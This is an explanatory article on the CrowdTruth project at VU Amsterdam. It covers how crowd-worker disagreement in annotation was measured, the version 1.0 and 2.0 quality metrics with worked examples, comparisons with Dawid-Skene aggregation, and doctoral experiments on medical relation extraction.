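# Lora Aroyo's PhD students and the CrowdTruth research group at VU Amsterdam

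## The group and the assumption it challenged, 2013 to 2015

CrowdTruth was a research project at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam on how to collect human judgments about data and what to do when people disagree. Lora Aroyo, a computer scientist at the university, led it. Her closest collaborator was Chris Welty, who worked at IBM Research when the project began and moved to Google in 2014. IBM wanted to adapt Watson, its question-answering system, to medicine, and for that it needed many medical sentences in which people had marked what each sentence states. Aroyo and Welty had many crowd workers, people who do small annotation tasks for pay through an online platform, mark the same sentence. The workers often gave different answers. Researchers usually treated such differences as error and tried to get rid of them, but the CrowdTruth group measured them because it believed they carry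 information about the sentence, the workers and the categories the workers could choose from.

### How researchers normally made ground truth

An annotation is a label that a person attaches to a piece of data, for example that a given sentence says a drug treats a disease. Ground truth, or a gold standard, is the set of human annotations that developers take as correct when they train or test a system. If the ground truth contains mistakes, the system learns them in training and then scores higher on the test for repeating them.

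In *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, Aroyo and Welty (2013) described the usual annotation procedure from their own experience. A few experts annotate some documents separately, compare results, argue over the differences, and add a rule to the written guidelines for each kind of case they disagreed on. They repeat this, sometimes for as long as a year.

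The rounds end when inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often different people give the same item the same annotation, is high enough. The standard statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 80 percent of yes-or-no items and would agree on 50 percent by guessing, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In an earlier medical task that Aroyo and Welty used for comparison, experts needed eight months and ten pages of instructions to score above 0.6, even though the task covered only five relations. People who use this procedure treat a high κ as a sign of good data because they assume that every item has one right answer and that careful annotators will find it.

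After that, a single annotator labels each item in most of the data, often more than 90 percent of it according to *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015). When several people annotate the same item, developers commonly take a majority vote and discard the other annotations. An item on which annotators split 8 to 7 then looks the same in the ground truth as one on which all 15 agreed.

### The 2013 experiment

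Aroyo and Welty tested the assumption on relation extraction, the task of identifying from a sentence how two things it mentions are related. Programs could find the names of people and places with an F1 score above 0.8, but their scores on relations rarely passed 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported items that are right) and recall (the share of right items found). Aroyo and Welty suspected that programs and human annotators both struggle because one relation can be expressed in many ways and one phrase can express several relations.

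The researchers took their relations from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical vocabulary. They took their sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles, choosing ones that mention two terms UMLS already links. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower saw a sentence with the two terms highlighted and ticked every relation they thought it expressed, from a list of twelve such as TREATS, CAUSES and SYMPTOM, or else NONE or OTHER. The instructions consisted of two sentences, plus a definition and an example for each relation. The researchers did not tell the workers which relation UMLS gave for the pair, because experts who knew it had tended to choose it even when the sentence did not express it.

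The researchers tested how many workers each sentence needed by running trials with 10, 20 and 30. The spread of answers looked the same at 20 and 30 but different at 10, and in further trials, the lowest number that gave a stable spread was 15. The final run used 90 sentences with 15 workers each. Two medical experts did the same task, and two other experts then judged both sets of answers. For each relation on each sentence, the workers or the experts passed if they had cast at least one vote for a reasonable reading and none for an unreasonable one.

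| Measure | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the twelve relations | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The same average without ASSOCIATED WITH | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Most popular relation is a correct reading | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Order of popularity is correct | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Aroyo and Welty relied on the first row to conclude that the crowd reproduced the range of reasonable readings better than the experts did. The second row, calculated from their figures for each relation, shows that this lead depends entirely on ASSOCIATED WITH, a loose relation that overlaps with most of the others, on which the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. The experts did better on seven of the twelve relations. They also did much better at giving the most popular answer, so a developer who wanted one label per sentence would have done better to use experts.

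The experiment does support a more limited conclusion that is still useful. Lay workers with almost no training came close to medical experts, in days instead of months, and the minority answers were often defensible. Aroyo and Welty conceded that their approach "can be seen as self-promoting", because it is easier for any system to score well if more answers count as correct.

### The seven myths

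By 2015 Aroyo and Welty had turned these results into a general attack on annotation practice, organized as seven "myths".

| Myth | The practice behind it |
|---|---|
| One truth | Assume one correct interpretation for every item |
| Disagreement is bad | Avoid or reduce differences between annotators |
| Detailed guidelines help | Add instructions wherever people keep disagreeing |
| One is enough | Have one person annotate most items |
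| Experts are better | Prefer annotators with domain knowledge |
| All examples are created equal | Give clear and unclear items the same weight |
| Once done, forever valid | Reuse old annotations without updating them |

The case against the second myth uses pairs of sentences like these. The first states that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose TREATS. The second states that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT in the Second World War against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from the mention of the shortage that antibiotics treat the disease, but the sentence never states it, and the workers split between TREATS and PREVENTS. The workers disagreed where the language was unclear. A program learning how English expresses treatment should give the first sentence more weight than the second, and a majority vote would hide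 the difference.

Aroyo and Welty's best example against detailed guidelines comes from ACE, a widely used set of annotated news text. Its rules told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators therefore had to record that Monica Lewinsky was located in the nation's capital, based on a sentence about her coming "here" to get away from the chaos there. The rule made annotators agree on a reading that many people would reject. But one example doesn't show that detailed guidelines do harm in general, and Aroyo and Welty did not compare systems trained on data annotated with and without them. Their own experiment also provides some evidence in favor of guidelines. In the early rounds, lay workers misunderstood the medical sense of DIAGNOSE, and a short definition with an example brought them into line with the experts. The researchers also dropped relations such as "may treat",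 which workers kept confusing with "treats". They too regarded some disagreement as a fault in the task, and they redesigned the task to fix it.

The evidence on experts is mixed for another reason. In early trials the two experts agreed with each other on only 30 percent of the sentences. The crowd's answers covered 81 percent of the experts' annotations, and its most popular answer covered 85 percent of the annotations on which the experts agreed. In the 2015 article these two figures are 91 and 95 percent, with no explanation of the change. A kind of mistake that only the experts made is more telling. Given a sentence about the first physician to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease, the experts marked CAUSES because they knew that one causes the other. The sentence mentions only a "relationship", so the crowd, reading literally, marked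 no relation. The literal answer is better for training a program to read text, though the experts' answer might be better for building a medical database.

### The claim that truth is relative

Aroyo and Welty opened the 2015 article with the claim that "truth is entirely relative" everywhere except in mathematics, and that it has more to do with what people agree on than with anything else. In the abstract of *Crowd Truth*, their 2013 paper for the Web Science conference, they had made the point more cautiously, about "certain annotation tasks".

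The examples support only the careful version. Readers can disagree about whether the DDT sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, but no number of votes would change whether antibiotics treat it. The complaint about experts, that they marked something medically true that the sentence did not state, depends on this distinction. The same distinction applies to the article's example of truth changing over time. Annotators might have labeled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, which shows that labels and attitudes change, but not that what he did is relative.

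The 2013 experiment contains an awkward case for the idea that truth is consensus, even if that idea applies only to interpretation, as it does in much of the article. One sentence described *Staphylococcus aureus* as another important cause of pneumonia and a streptococcus as an important cause of pneumonia in newborns. The task highlighted the streptococcus and the *first* mention of pneumonia. Twelve of fifteen workers chose CAUSES, but the expert judges marked this wrong because the sentence links the streptococcus to the second mention. If truth were consensus, it is hard to see how the judges could overrule twelve of fifteen workers. Aroyo and Welty remarked that one could argue for the workers' reading, which is fair, but that argument would rest on the sentence rather than on how many workers agreed.

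Most of the method works without relativism. Counting the votes for each relation, scoring how clearly a sentence expresses it and giving unclear sentences less weight require only that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading and that careful readers will choose different ones. Relativism becomes necessary only if the crowd's answers are the final standard, with nothing outside them that could show the crowd to be mistaken. The workers who misunderstood DIAGNOSE would then have been right until somebody gave them a definition. The group did not treat the crowd's answers as final in 2013, when it brought in expert judges.

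### The triangle of disagreement

Disagreement is informative only if one knows where it comes from. Aroyo and Welty borrowed a model from C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, who in 1923 had drawn meaning as a triangle of a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it. In annotation, the sign is the item to annotate, called the media unit, which can be a sentence, an image, a video fragment or a sound. The interpreter is the worker, and the possible referents are the available annotations. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues called the adapted version the triangle of disagreement in *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018). Any corner can cause disagreement, and a problem at one corner affects the measurements at the other two.

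A sentence from the 2013 experiment illustrates all three. It describes methylergometrine as a drug "most commonly used to prevent or control excessive bleeding", and annotators voted on how the drug relates to bleeding. TREATS received 8 votes, PREVENTS 5, CAUSES and LOCATION 2 each, and DIAGNOSE and SYMPTOM 1 each.

The main split is between TREATS and PREVENTS, because the sentence contains the phrase "prevent or control" and so expresses both relations. The choice of labels adds to the split, since TREATS stands for therapeutic use and PREVENTS for preventative use, and stopping a hemorrhage before it gets worse is arguably some of each. The stray votes for SYMPTOM and DIAGNOSE more likely come from workers who misread the task or clicked at random. The expert judges accepted TREATS and PREVENTS and rejected the other four relations. They also thought the ranking was wrong, since the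 sentence expresses prevention just as clearly as treatment. A majority vote would have kept TREATS and discarded PREVENTS along with the noise.

### Version 1.0: from votes to scores

The group built the triangle into open-source software, now known as version 1.0. Inel, Khamkham and colleagues presented the software in *CrowdTruth* (2014) at the International Semantic Web Conference.

The software first prepared the material automatically so that workers would see only small, relevant pieces. It split text documents into sentences and filtered out unsuitable ones. Image-recognition services and a locally trained classifier selected the paintings and drawings from the Rijksmuseum that were likely to contain flowers. The software also divided videos from the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision into segments of up to about a minute and extracted still frames where the scene changed.

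Researchers then chose one of about 14 reusable task templates. In one, workers picked the relation between two medical terms. In another, they drew a box around every flower in a picture and named the flower, and in a third, they marked the events in a video. The software posted the job on CrowdFlower or Amazon Mechanical Turk, a similar platform, and stored each answer with a record of its origin.

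The metrics came last. The software turns each worker's answer into a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each annotation the worker chose, and adds the rows to get a vector for the media unit. The central score, the media unit-annotation score, is the cosine of the angle between that vector and a vector containing only the annotation in question. This equals the number of votes for the annotation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. For the methylergometrine sentence, the published votes for the twelve relations give a divisor of √(64 + 25 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 9.95, so TREATS scores 0.80, PREVENTS 0.50 and SYMPTOM 0.10. The highest score, here 0.80, is the clarity of the sentence. If every worker makes the same single choice, the clarity is 1.

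To score workers, the software compares each person's answers with the sum of everybody else's. If three workers had each ticked a single relation for methylergometrine, the cosine would be 0.76 for the one who chose TREATS, 0.42 for PREVENTS and 0 for SYMPTOM. Because one low value means little, the software averages over all the units a worker has done. It also compares workers in pairs, using the κ that the older practice used to grade whole datasets, to distinguish a minority who agree with each other from people who agree with nobody. The software scores the annotations too. Two relations that workers often choose together are probably hard to tell apart, and a relation that never scores high on any sentence may be one that language seldom expresses clearly.

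The worker scores risk being circular, because the group used disagreement both to find ambiguous sentences and to remove bad workers. Guillermo Soberón, Aroyo, Welty, Inel and two IBM colleagues addressed this in a workshop paper in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Crowdsourcing the Semantic Web*, edited by Acosta, Aroyo and colleagues (2013). They assumed that honest differences cluster around the plausible options, while careless answers scatter. To test this, they picked out the poor workers by hand in two sets of 90 sentences, then checked whether the disagreement scores identified the same workers. In the set from Mechanical Turk, where poor workers supplied 11 percent of the annotations, the scores identified all 12 of them. In the other set, drawn from many platforms, poor workers supplied 30 percent of the annotations, and the scores identified only half of the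 20.

Soberón and his co-authors then checked the written reasons that workers had to give for problems such as nonsense text or the same phrase pasted every time. On the harder set, this raised accuracy from 88 to 95 percent and F1 from 0.66 to 0.88. The scores compared each worker with the crowd, so they needed most of the crowd to be conscientious. In *The Three Sides of CrowdTruth*, Aroyo and Welty (2014) reported that spam detection also improves when the worker scores account for how clear the sentences and relations are. The 2018 metrics later built this idea into every formula.

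The evidence outside medicine was more limited. Inel, Aroyo, Welty and Robert-Jan Sips had applied the method to events in newspaper articles in a paper for another 2013 workshop, whose proceedings van Erp, Hollink and colleagues (2013) edited as *Detection, Representation, and Exploitation of Events in the Semantic Web*. The four researchers had to supply fixed lists of event types, places and times so that answers from different sentences were comparable. For images and video, Inel and colleagues showed that the software could produce the scores, but they did not test whether a low score indicated an ambiguous picture.

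### The people and their theses

The group had ties to both the university and IBM. Aroyo, then an associate professor, won IBM Faculty Awards in 2012 and 2013 for this work. Welty had been on the technical leadership team for Watson and its match on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The first experiments also grew out of the Machine Reading program at DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency. Sips worked at IBM's Center for Advanced Studies in the Netherlands, which Anca Dumitrache and Oana Inel listed as a second affiliation alongside VU in 2014. Inel, who names Aroyo as her doctoral supervisor, held IBM PhD fellowships for two consecutive years, from 2016 to 2018.

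Dumitrache and Inel both wrote their theses at VU. Dumitrache's, from 2019, is "Truth in Disagreement - Crowdsourcing Labeled Data for Natural Language Processing", and Inel's, from 2022, is "Understanding Events: A Diversity-driven Human-Machine Approach". Both titles appear in the list of dissertations from SIKS, the Dutch research school for information and knowledge systems. *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (van der Meer, 2025) reprints this list up to March 2025. The list also has two VU theses on neighboring subjects by people who had published with Aroyo: Riste Gligorov's on games in audiovisual collections (2018) and Chris Dijkshoorn's on using crowds with specialist knowledge to improve access to cultural heritage (2019).

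According to the biography for his talk *Learning from disagreement in unskilled crowdsourcing*, Benjamin Timmermans wrote a master's thesis with IBM Research on disagreement in question answering, continued the work for three years as a researcher at VU, and then joined the IBM center. The SIKS list of PhD theses does not include one by him.

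## The CrowdTruth 2.0 metrics, 2018

Version 1.0 scored sentences and workers separately, so a problem with one distorted the score of the other. It compared each worker's answer with those of the other workers on the same sentence. If fifteen careful workers read an unclear sentence and split evenly among three relations, each gets a cosine of 4/√66, or about 0.49, while on a sentence with one obvious reading each would get 1. A good worker who happened to receive many unclear sentences therefore looked like a bad one. Careless workers, in turn, made clear sentences look ambiguous. If six of ten workers choose the right relation for a clear sentence and the other four click the first option without reading, the clarity score falls from 1 to 6/√52, or about 0.83.

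In their 2018 workshop paper, Dumitrache and colleagues tried to remove both errors. Version 2.0 has a score for each corner of the triangle of disagreement, and each score is an average weighted by the other scores. An unreliable worker therefore has less effect on a sentence's score, and an unclear sentence has less effect on a worker's score.

### Turning answers into vectors

Version 2.0 still represents each worker's answer as a row of zeros and ones, called the worker vector, and adds these vectors up to get the media unit vector.

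In a closed task, workers choose from a fixed list, so every media unit has the same set of possible annotations. In an open-ended task, workers highlight words or type keywords, so the possible annotations for a unit are the ones its workers gave, and researchers know them only after collecting all the answers. If one worker types "barking dog" and another types "dog barking", their answers count as complete disagreement in the vectors unless somebody merges the two phrases first.

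### The formulas

Everything rests on a measure of how similar two vectors x and y are, the weighted cosine:

cos(x, y) = Σₐ xₐ·yₐ·AQS(a) / √( Σₐ xₐ²·AQS(a) × Σₐ yₐ²·AQS(a) )

The sums run over all annotations a, and AQS(a) is the quality of annotation a, defined below. Two workers who made the same choices get 1, and two who share no choice get 0. An annotation with a low AQS has little effect on the result.

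The media unit quality score, UQS, is the average similarity between all pairs of workers i and j who annotated unit u. Pairs of good workers count for more:

UQS(u) = Σᵢⱼ cos(i, j, u)·WQS(i)·WQS(j) / Σᵢⱼ WQS(i)·WQS(j)

Here cos(i, j, u) is the weighted cosine between the two workers' vectors on that unit. The worker quality score, WQS, is a product of two kinds of agreement:

WQS(i) = WWA(i) × WUA(i)

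Worker-worker agreement, WWA, compares worker i with every other person who annotated the same units, one at a time. The average gives more weight to good colleagues and clear units:

WWA(i) = Σⱼᵤ cos(i, j, u)·WQS(j)·UQS(u) / Σⱼᵤ WQS(j)·UQS(u)

Worker-unit agreement, WUA, compares worker i with the combined votes of everybody else on each unit, again with more weight on clear units:

WUA(i) = Σᵤ cos(i, rest, u)·UQS(u) / Σᵤ UQS(u)

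The annotation quality score, AQS, exists only for closed tasks, because it follows one annotation across many units. In open-ended tasks it stays at 1. It starts from the probability that worker i chooses annotation a on a unit where worker j has chosen it:

Pₐ(i|j) = Σᵤ UQS(u)·[both chose a] / Σᵤ UQS(u)·[j chose a]

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If j chose TREATS on four equally clear sentences and i also chose it on three of them, the probability is 0.75. AQS is the average over all pairs, weighted by worker quality:

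AQS(a) = Σᵢⱼ WQS(i)·WQS(j)·Pₐ(i|j) / Σᵢⱼ WQS(i)·WQS(j)

In the medical sample that the CrowdTruth group published with its software tutorial, TREATS scores 0.83 and CAUSES 0.71, while the vaguer ASSOCIATED WITH scores 0.26.

The media unit-annotation score, UAS, is the one that most users want. It is the share of workers who chose annotation a for unit u, weighted by their quality:

UAS(u, a) = Σᵢ [i chose a]·WQS(i) / Σᵢ WQS(i)

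Version 1.0 used a cosine here, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. TREATS scored 0.80 on the methylergometrine sentence in version 1.0 and scores 8/15, or 0.53, in version 2.0 with equal worker weights.

Because each score depends on the others, the software cannot calculate any of them first. It sets them all to 1, recalculates each from the previous round's values, and repeats. Dumitrache and colleagues stop when the changes in a round add up to less than a threshold, whose value they do not specify. The library's code, which Scrutinizer's *crowdtruth.models.metrics* reproduces, stops when every score has changed by less than 0.001.

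### A worked example

Suppose three workers label one sentence. A and B choose TREATS, and C chooses both TREATS and CAUSES. With all weights at 1, A and B have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.707, with C. UQS is the average of the three pairwise similarities, (1 + 0.707 + 0.707)/3 = 0.805.

| Worker | Choices | WWA | WUA | WQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | TREATS | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.763 |
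| C | TREATS, CAUSES | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |

One of the three workers chose CAUSES, so its score with equal weights is 0.333. With the new worker weights, the score falls to 0.5/(0.763 + 0.763 + 0.5) = 0.247. TREATS stays at 1 because all three workers chose it.

That is only the first round, and later rounds depend on the type of task. If the task is open-ended, C's weight stays at 0.5 while A's and B's weights rise because they agree with each other, and the library's code gives CAUSES a final score of about 0.23. If the task is closed and this is the only sentence, the AQS of CAUSES falls to practically zero because nobody but C ever chose it. CAUSES then drops out of the cosine, which makes all three workers look identical. C's weight returns to 1 and the score for CAUSES returns to 0.333, but UQS rises to 1, the value for a perfectly clear sentence, although a third of the workers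 saw a second reading in it.

In a real dataset, CAUSES would have a reasonable AQS because workers agree on it elsewhere. If we replace the AQS values of 1 with the two from the group's medical sample, the first round gives C a weight of 0.54 and A and B a weight of 0.79, and CAUSES scores 0.26.

### The careful minority

C may be the best reader of the three. The methylergometrine sentence expressed two relations, and a worker who ticked both had read it better than one who ticked only the first that fitted. Version 2.0 still gives the worker who ticked both less weight, because it calculates worker quality entirely from agreement with other workers. The group built the metrics to preserve disagreement, but they penalize workers for disagreeing. They do so twice, because the formula multiplies WWA and WUA, which measure nearly the same thing.

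CrowdTruth still preserves more than a majority vote, which would have discarded CAUSES. Its defenders can also argue that one sentence has little effect on worker quality, which is averaged over many units, with unclear units counting for less. Suppose a worker's similarity to the others is 0.2 on a sentence with a UQS of 0.1 and 0.9 on a sentence with a UQS of 0.9. The plain average is 0.55, but the weighted average is 0.83. A sentence about goiter in the group's tutorial data fits this argument. Only one worker out of fifteen chose NONE, but the score for NONE rose from 0.067 to 0.094 because that worker had a better record than most of the others.

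This correction fails for workers who have annotated few units. The formula divides by the sum of the clarity weights, so the weights affect only the balance among a worker's own units. If the worker in the example above had annotated only the unclear sentence, the average would be 0.2 however low the sentence's UQS was. Version 2.0 therefore corrects the old error for people who annotated a mixture of clear and unclear sentences, but people who received only unclear ones still get low scores. One person in the tutorial data annotated a single sentence and got a WQS of 0.12.

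It also fails for people who consistently differ from the majority, because averaging over more units cancels out only occasional differences. Suppose ten workers label a whole dataset, and on every sentence eight choose one relation and the same two choose another. After one round, the eight have a WQS of 0.75 and the two have 0.014. The score for the minority's reading drops from 0.20 to 0.005. Dumitrache and colleagues describe WWA as useful for finding "communities of thought", but a single average per worker cannot distinguish two people who always agree with each other from two who click at random.

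The clarity weights themselves come from agreement. If most workers miss a subtle second reading, they agree with one another and the sentence gets a high UQS, as it did in the worked example. Disagreeing with them then lowers a worker's weight more than disagreeing on a sentence that everybody finds hard. In the 2013 sentence about streptococcus and pneumonia, twelve of fifteen workers chose a relation that the expert judges rejected. Version 2.0 would have rated that sentence fairly clear and lowered the weight of anyone who had read it correctly.

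Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how much this matters on real answers, using two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means. In DICES-350, a later dataset by Aroyo and others, 123 people had rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of the 207 workers were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by WQS and removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. They did the same with average kappa and with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming.

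WQS did badly. On DICES-350, removing a few people by kappa or MACE identified spammers better than removing nobody, but removing people by WQS or at random soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. WQS also reduced the variety of the remaining answers more than the other methods did, and on DICES-350 it moved the average rating away from the genuine annotators' average fastest.

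The main reason is that the spammers answered less randomly than the CrowdTruth group had assumed. Most answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. A person who always picks the most popular answer agrees with many people, so their WQS stays high. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, WQS identified them well. The CrowdTruth group had assumed in its 2013 work on spam that careless answers scatter, and version 2.0 depends on the same assumption.

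Both datasets consist of opinions, on which people differ more than they do over what a medical sentence states. Removing people is also harsher than giving them less weight, though the loop can come close to removing them. On one sentence in the tutorial data, the score of a relation chosen by one worker in fifteen fell from 0.067 to 0.00004. That worker had chosen PART OF for what appears to be a definition of a type of hypertension, so the result was probably right. But the formulas would do the same to a careful worker with the same record of disagreement.

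### Comparison with Dawid-Skene models

Statisticians had a different answer to unreliable annotators long before CrowdTruth. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model in which each item has one true label that nobody observes, and each annotator w has a table of error rates. The entry π_w(j, g) is the probability that w answers g when the truth is j. If P(j) is the overall frequency of label j, and g_w is the answer that w gave, then

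P(truth is j, given the answers) ∝ P(j) × Π_w π_w(j, g_w)

where Π_w means multiplying over all annotators who labeled the item. The method, called expectation maximization, usually starts with the majority vote as a guess at the truth. It works out everyone's error rates from that guess, uses the error rates to revise the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle.

The model can overrule a majority. Suppose two labels are equally common, one worker who is right 90 percent of the time says TREATS, and two who are right 60 percent of the time say CAUSES. The model compares 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 with 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, which gives TREATS a probability of 0.8. If a worker reliably confuses two labels, the model can also use its error tables to read that worker's answers in reverse, while CrowdTruth can only give them less weight.

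The two methods also measure different things. A Dawid-Skene probability expresses uncertainty about which single label is true, and that uncertainty disappears as more people answer. If workers who are each right 70 percent of the time split 8 to 7 between two equally common labels, the leading label has a probability of 0.70. If 150 such workers split 80 to 70, the probability is above 0.999. With equal weights, UAS is 0.53 in both cases. That is the better description if the sentence really has two readings, because near-certainty about one label would be wrong. But if the sentence has one right answer, adding more workers does not bring UAS any closer to it.

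Dawid-Skene models also have the minority problem, because they too estimate reliability from agreement among annotators, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as "a popularity contest for labels". In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, split 80/20 into two groups whose true opinions differed on some items. As the share of divisive items grew, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's opinion. Ivey and colleagues' own model, NUTMEG, estimates one true label per group and recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of individual competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, researchers must know or guess which group each annotator belongs to.

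Ivey and colleagues criticize CrowdTruth 2.0 for not modeling where disagreement comes from and for not producing training labels. The first criticism is fair if they mean that it doesn't model the annotators' backgrounds. The second is too strong, because a developer can train a system directly on UAS values.

Dumitrache and colleagues reported no experiment in the 2018 paper, which presents the metrics as ongoing work and leaves comparison with similar methods for later. They also did not prove that the loop always converges, or that it would reach the same scores from a different starting point. Dawid-Skene models have a firmer theoretical basis, with known rates at which the estimates approach the truth when the model's assumptions hold. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that a plain majority vote can do better when those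 assumptions fail, for example when some workers are expert on only one type of item.

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, by Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, compared an earlier version of the metrics with majority vote. In March 2018, an anonymous peer reviewer also raised the missing comparison, suggesting that they add expectation maximization. The reviewer pointed out that users have to choose a UAS threshold above which an annotation counts as present, and can find the best one only by checking against answers they already trust.

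In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) used simulated workers to compare CrowdTruth 2.0 and expectation maximization with majority vote. They varied the number of workers from 3 to 40, labels from 2 to 20 and items from 50 to 2,000, and ran each combination ten times. In 420 settings with less skilled workers, CrowdTruth 2.0 was significantly more accurate than majority vote in 55 (13.1 percent), and expectation maximization was in 59 (14.0 percent). CrowdTruth did best with five to seven labels and expectation maximization with two or three. With only three workers, CrowdTruth gave the same results as majority vote. With skilled workers, majority vote left little room for improvement, and CrowdTruth beat it in 3 of 70 settings.

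CrowdTruth and expectation maximization differed significantly in 27 of the 420 settings. CrowdTruth did better in 14 of these and expectation maximization in 13. At the 5 percent significance level, about 21 such differences would appear by chance. However, all 13 settings where expectation maximization did better had two labels and at least 13 workers, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The settings where CrowdTruth did better were scattered, and it also beat majority vote in only six of them.

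The simulation gave every item exactly one right label and made the errors random, so it could not test CrowdTruth's main purpose, which is to describe ambiguous items well. It does show that the more complicated weighting seldom helps when the goal is one correct label, partly because majority vote is hard to improve on. Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found that most statistical models do worse than majority vote when at least five mostly reliable people label each item.

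### The software library

The group implemented the metrics in CrowdTruth-core, an open-source Python library. The CrowdTruth page on GitHub lists it alongside the old version 1.0. The library reads results from Amazon Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. In a short configuration, the user names the columns that hold the data and the answers, specifies whether the task is open-ended and, for a closed task, lists the possible annotations. The library discards any unit that only one worker annotated, because there is no agreement to calculate.

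It returns three tables. The first gives UQS and all the UAS values for each media unit, the second gives WQS and its two components for each worker, and the third gives AQS for each annotation in a closed task. The tables also contain the values from before the loop took effect, so a user can compare the two sets to see whose votes the loop has suppressed, then read those workers' answers before accepting the result.

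The library is still available but hardly maintained. RepositoryStats' *CrowdTruth / CrowdTruth-core* lists version 2.1, from October 5, 2018, as the latest release and shows only one change between January 2022 and March 2025. PyPI, the standard site for Python packages, offers version 2.1 as source code or as a ready-built file for Python 2, which is long obsolete. PyPI also hosts crowdtruth-fork, a separate copy built for Python 3.

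Some researchers have chosen other tools for this reason. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) used Crowd-Kit, a library that includes Dawid-Skene and several related methods, because it was better maintained than CrowdTruth. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) also used Crowd-Kit and compared its new method with majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two others, but not with CrowdTruth.

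## What the doctoral research tested and found, 2015 to 2022

Dumitrache and Inel ran larger experiments than those of 2013 and compared the crowd's labels with expert labels, automatic labels and majority votes. On her website, Dumitrache describes her PhD as a study of how to interpret disagreement and use it to get better training data. Inel studied how text, images and video represent events, in fields such as history and politics. The group was still changing its metrics, so different studies used different versions. Newer models have superseded every program the researchers trained, so the programs' scores are only of historical interest, but the experiments still provide evidence about the quality of the labels.

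### Crowd labels against expert labels in medicine

In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017), Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty studied the medical relations from the 2013 experiment again, with far more data. They took 3,984 sentences from medical paper abstracts, again choosing ones that mention two terms linked in UMLS. Fifteen workers per sentence ticked the relations they saw. The researchers also had expert labels for 975 of the sentences, each from one third-year medical student who had just taken the US licensing exam.

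The crowd workers chose from the full list of relations, while the students only confirmed or rejected the relation that UMLS gave. Like the experts of 2013, some students marked a relation they knew to be true although the sentence did not express it. Some workers made a different error, marking TREATS between antivirals and antibiotics in a sentence that described both as influenza treatments.

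The researchers used the cosine score from version 1.0 to train one classifier for CAUSES and another for TREATS. Each classifier required a positive or negative label for every sentence and also accepted a weight. On one sentence, seven workers chose DIAGNOSE and three chose TREATS, which gave TREATS a score of 0.36. This was below the 0.5 cutoff, so the sentence became a negative example for the TREATS classifier, with a weight of 0.64 instead of 1.

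| Training labels for the 975 sentences | F1, CAUSES | F1, TREATS |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, weighted by score | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| Medical students | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| Automatic, from UMLS links | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| One random crowd worker | 0.483 | 0.811 |

The differences in the TREATS column between the crowd, the students and the automatic labels are not statistically significant. Dumitrache and colleagues reported that the crowd's small lead over the students on CAUSES is significant. However, their test compares how many sentences each classifier gets right, and by that measure the student-trained classifier seems to have done better. The published precision and recall imply that, for every 100 sentences that express a cause, the crowd-trained classifier missed 26 and wrongly reported 57 others, for a total of 83 errors. The student-trained classifier missed 40 and wrongly reported 29,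 for a total of 69. The crowd's F1 is slightly higher because its classifier found more of the sentences that express a cause.

The test labels also depended on the researchers. They kept the answer where the crowd and the student agreed, and decided themselves where the two disagreed. They dropped 32 sentences for CAUSES and 15 for TREATS that they could not settle. The researchers acknowledged that dropping these sentences put their method at a disadvantage, since it was meant to describe such cases. But they also chose the cutoff of 0.5 because it gave the best results on these same test labels, and that choice could easily account for a lead of 0.004.

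The table shows that fifteen workers produce better training data than one. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on the crowd's majority vote, so the improvement could come from the number of workers, the CrowdTruth weights or both.

The crowd's advantage in price is clearer. Fifteen workers cost $0.66 per sentence and one student cost $2.00, so the crowd cost a third as much (the paper says two thirds). The researchers could therefore afford to label all 3,984 sentences, for about $2,600. With this larger training set, the crowd's labels scored higher than the automatic ones, at 0.880 to 0.736 on TREATS and 0.640 to 0.619 on CAUSES. The extra sentences did not improve the crowd's score on CAUSES, which had been 0.642 with a quarter of the data.

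In *Crowdsourcing Semantic Label Propagation in Relation Classification*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2018) copied paid crowd labels to sentences with similar meanings. This gave them about a hundred times as many labels and significantly improved a relation classifier.

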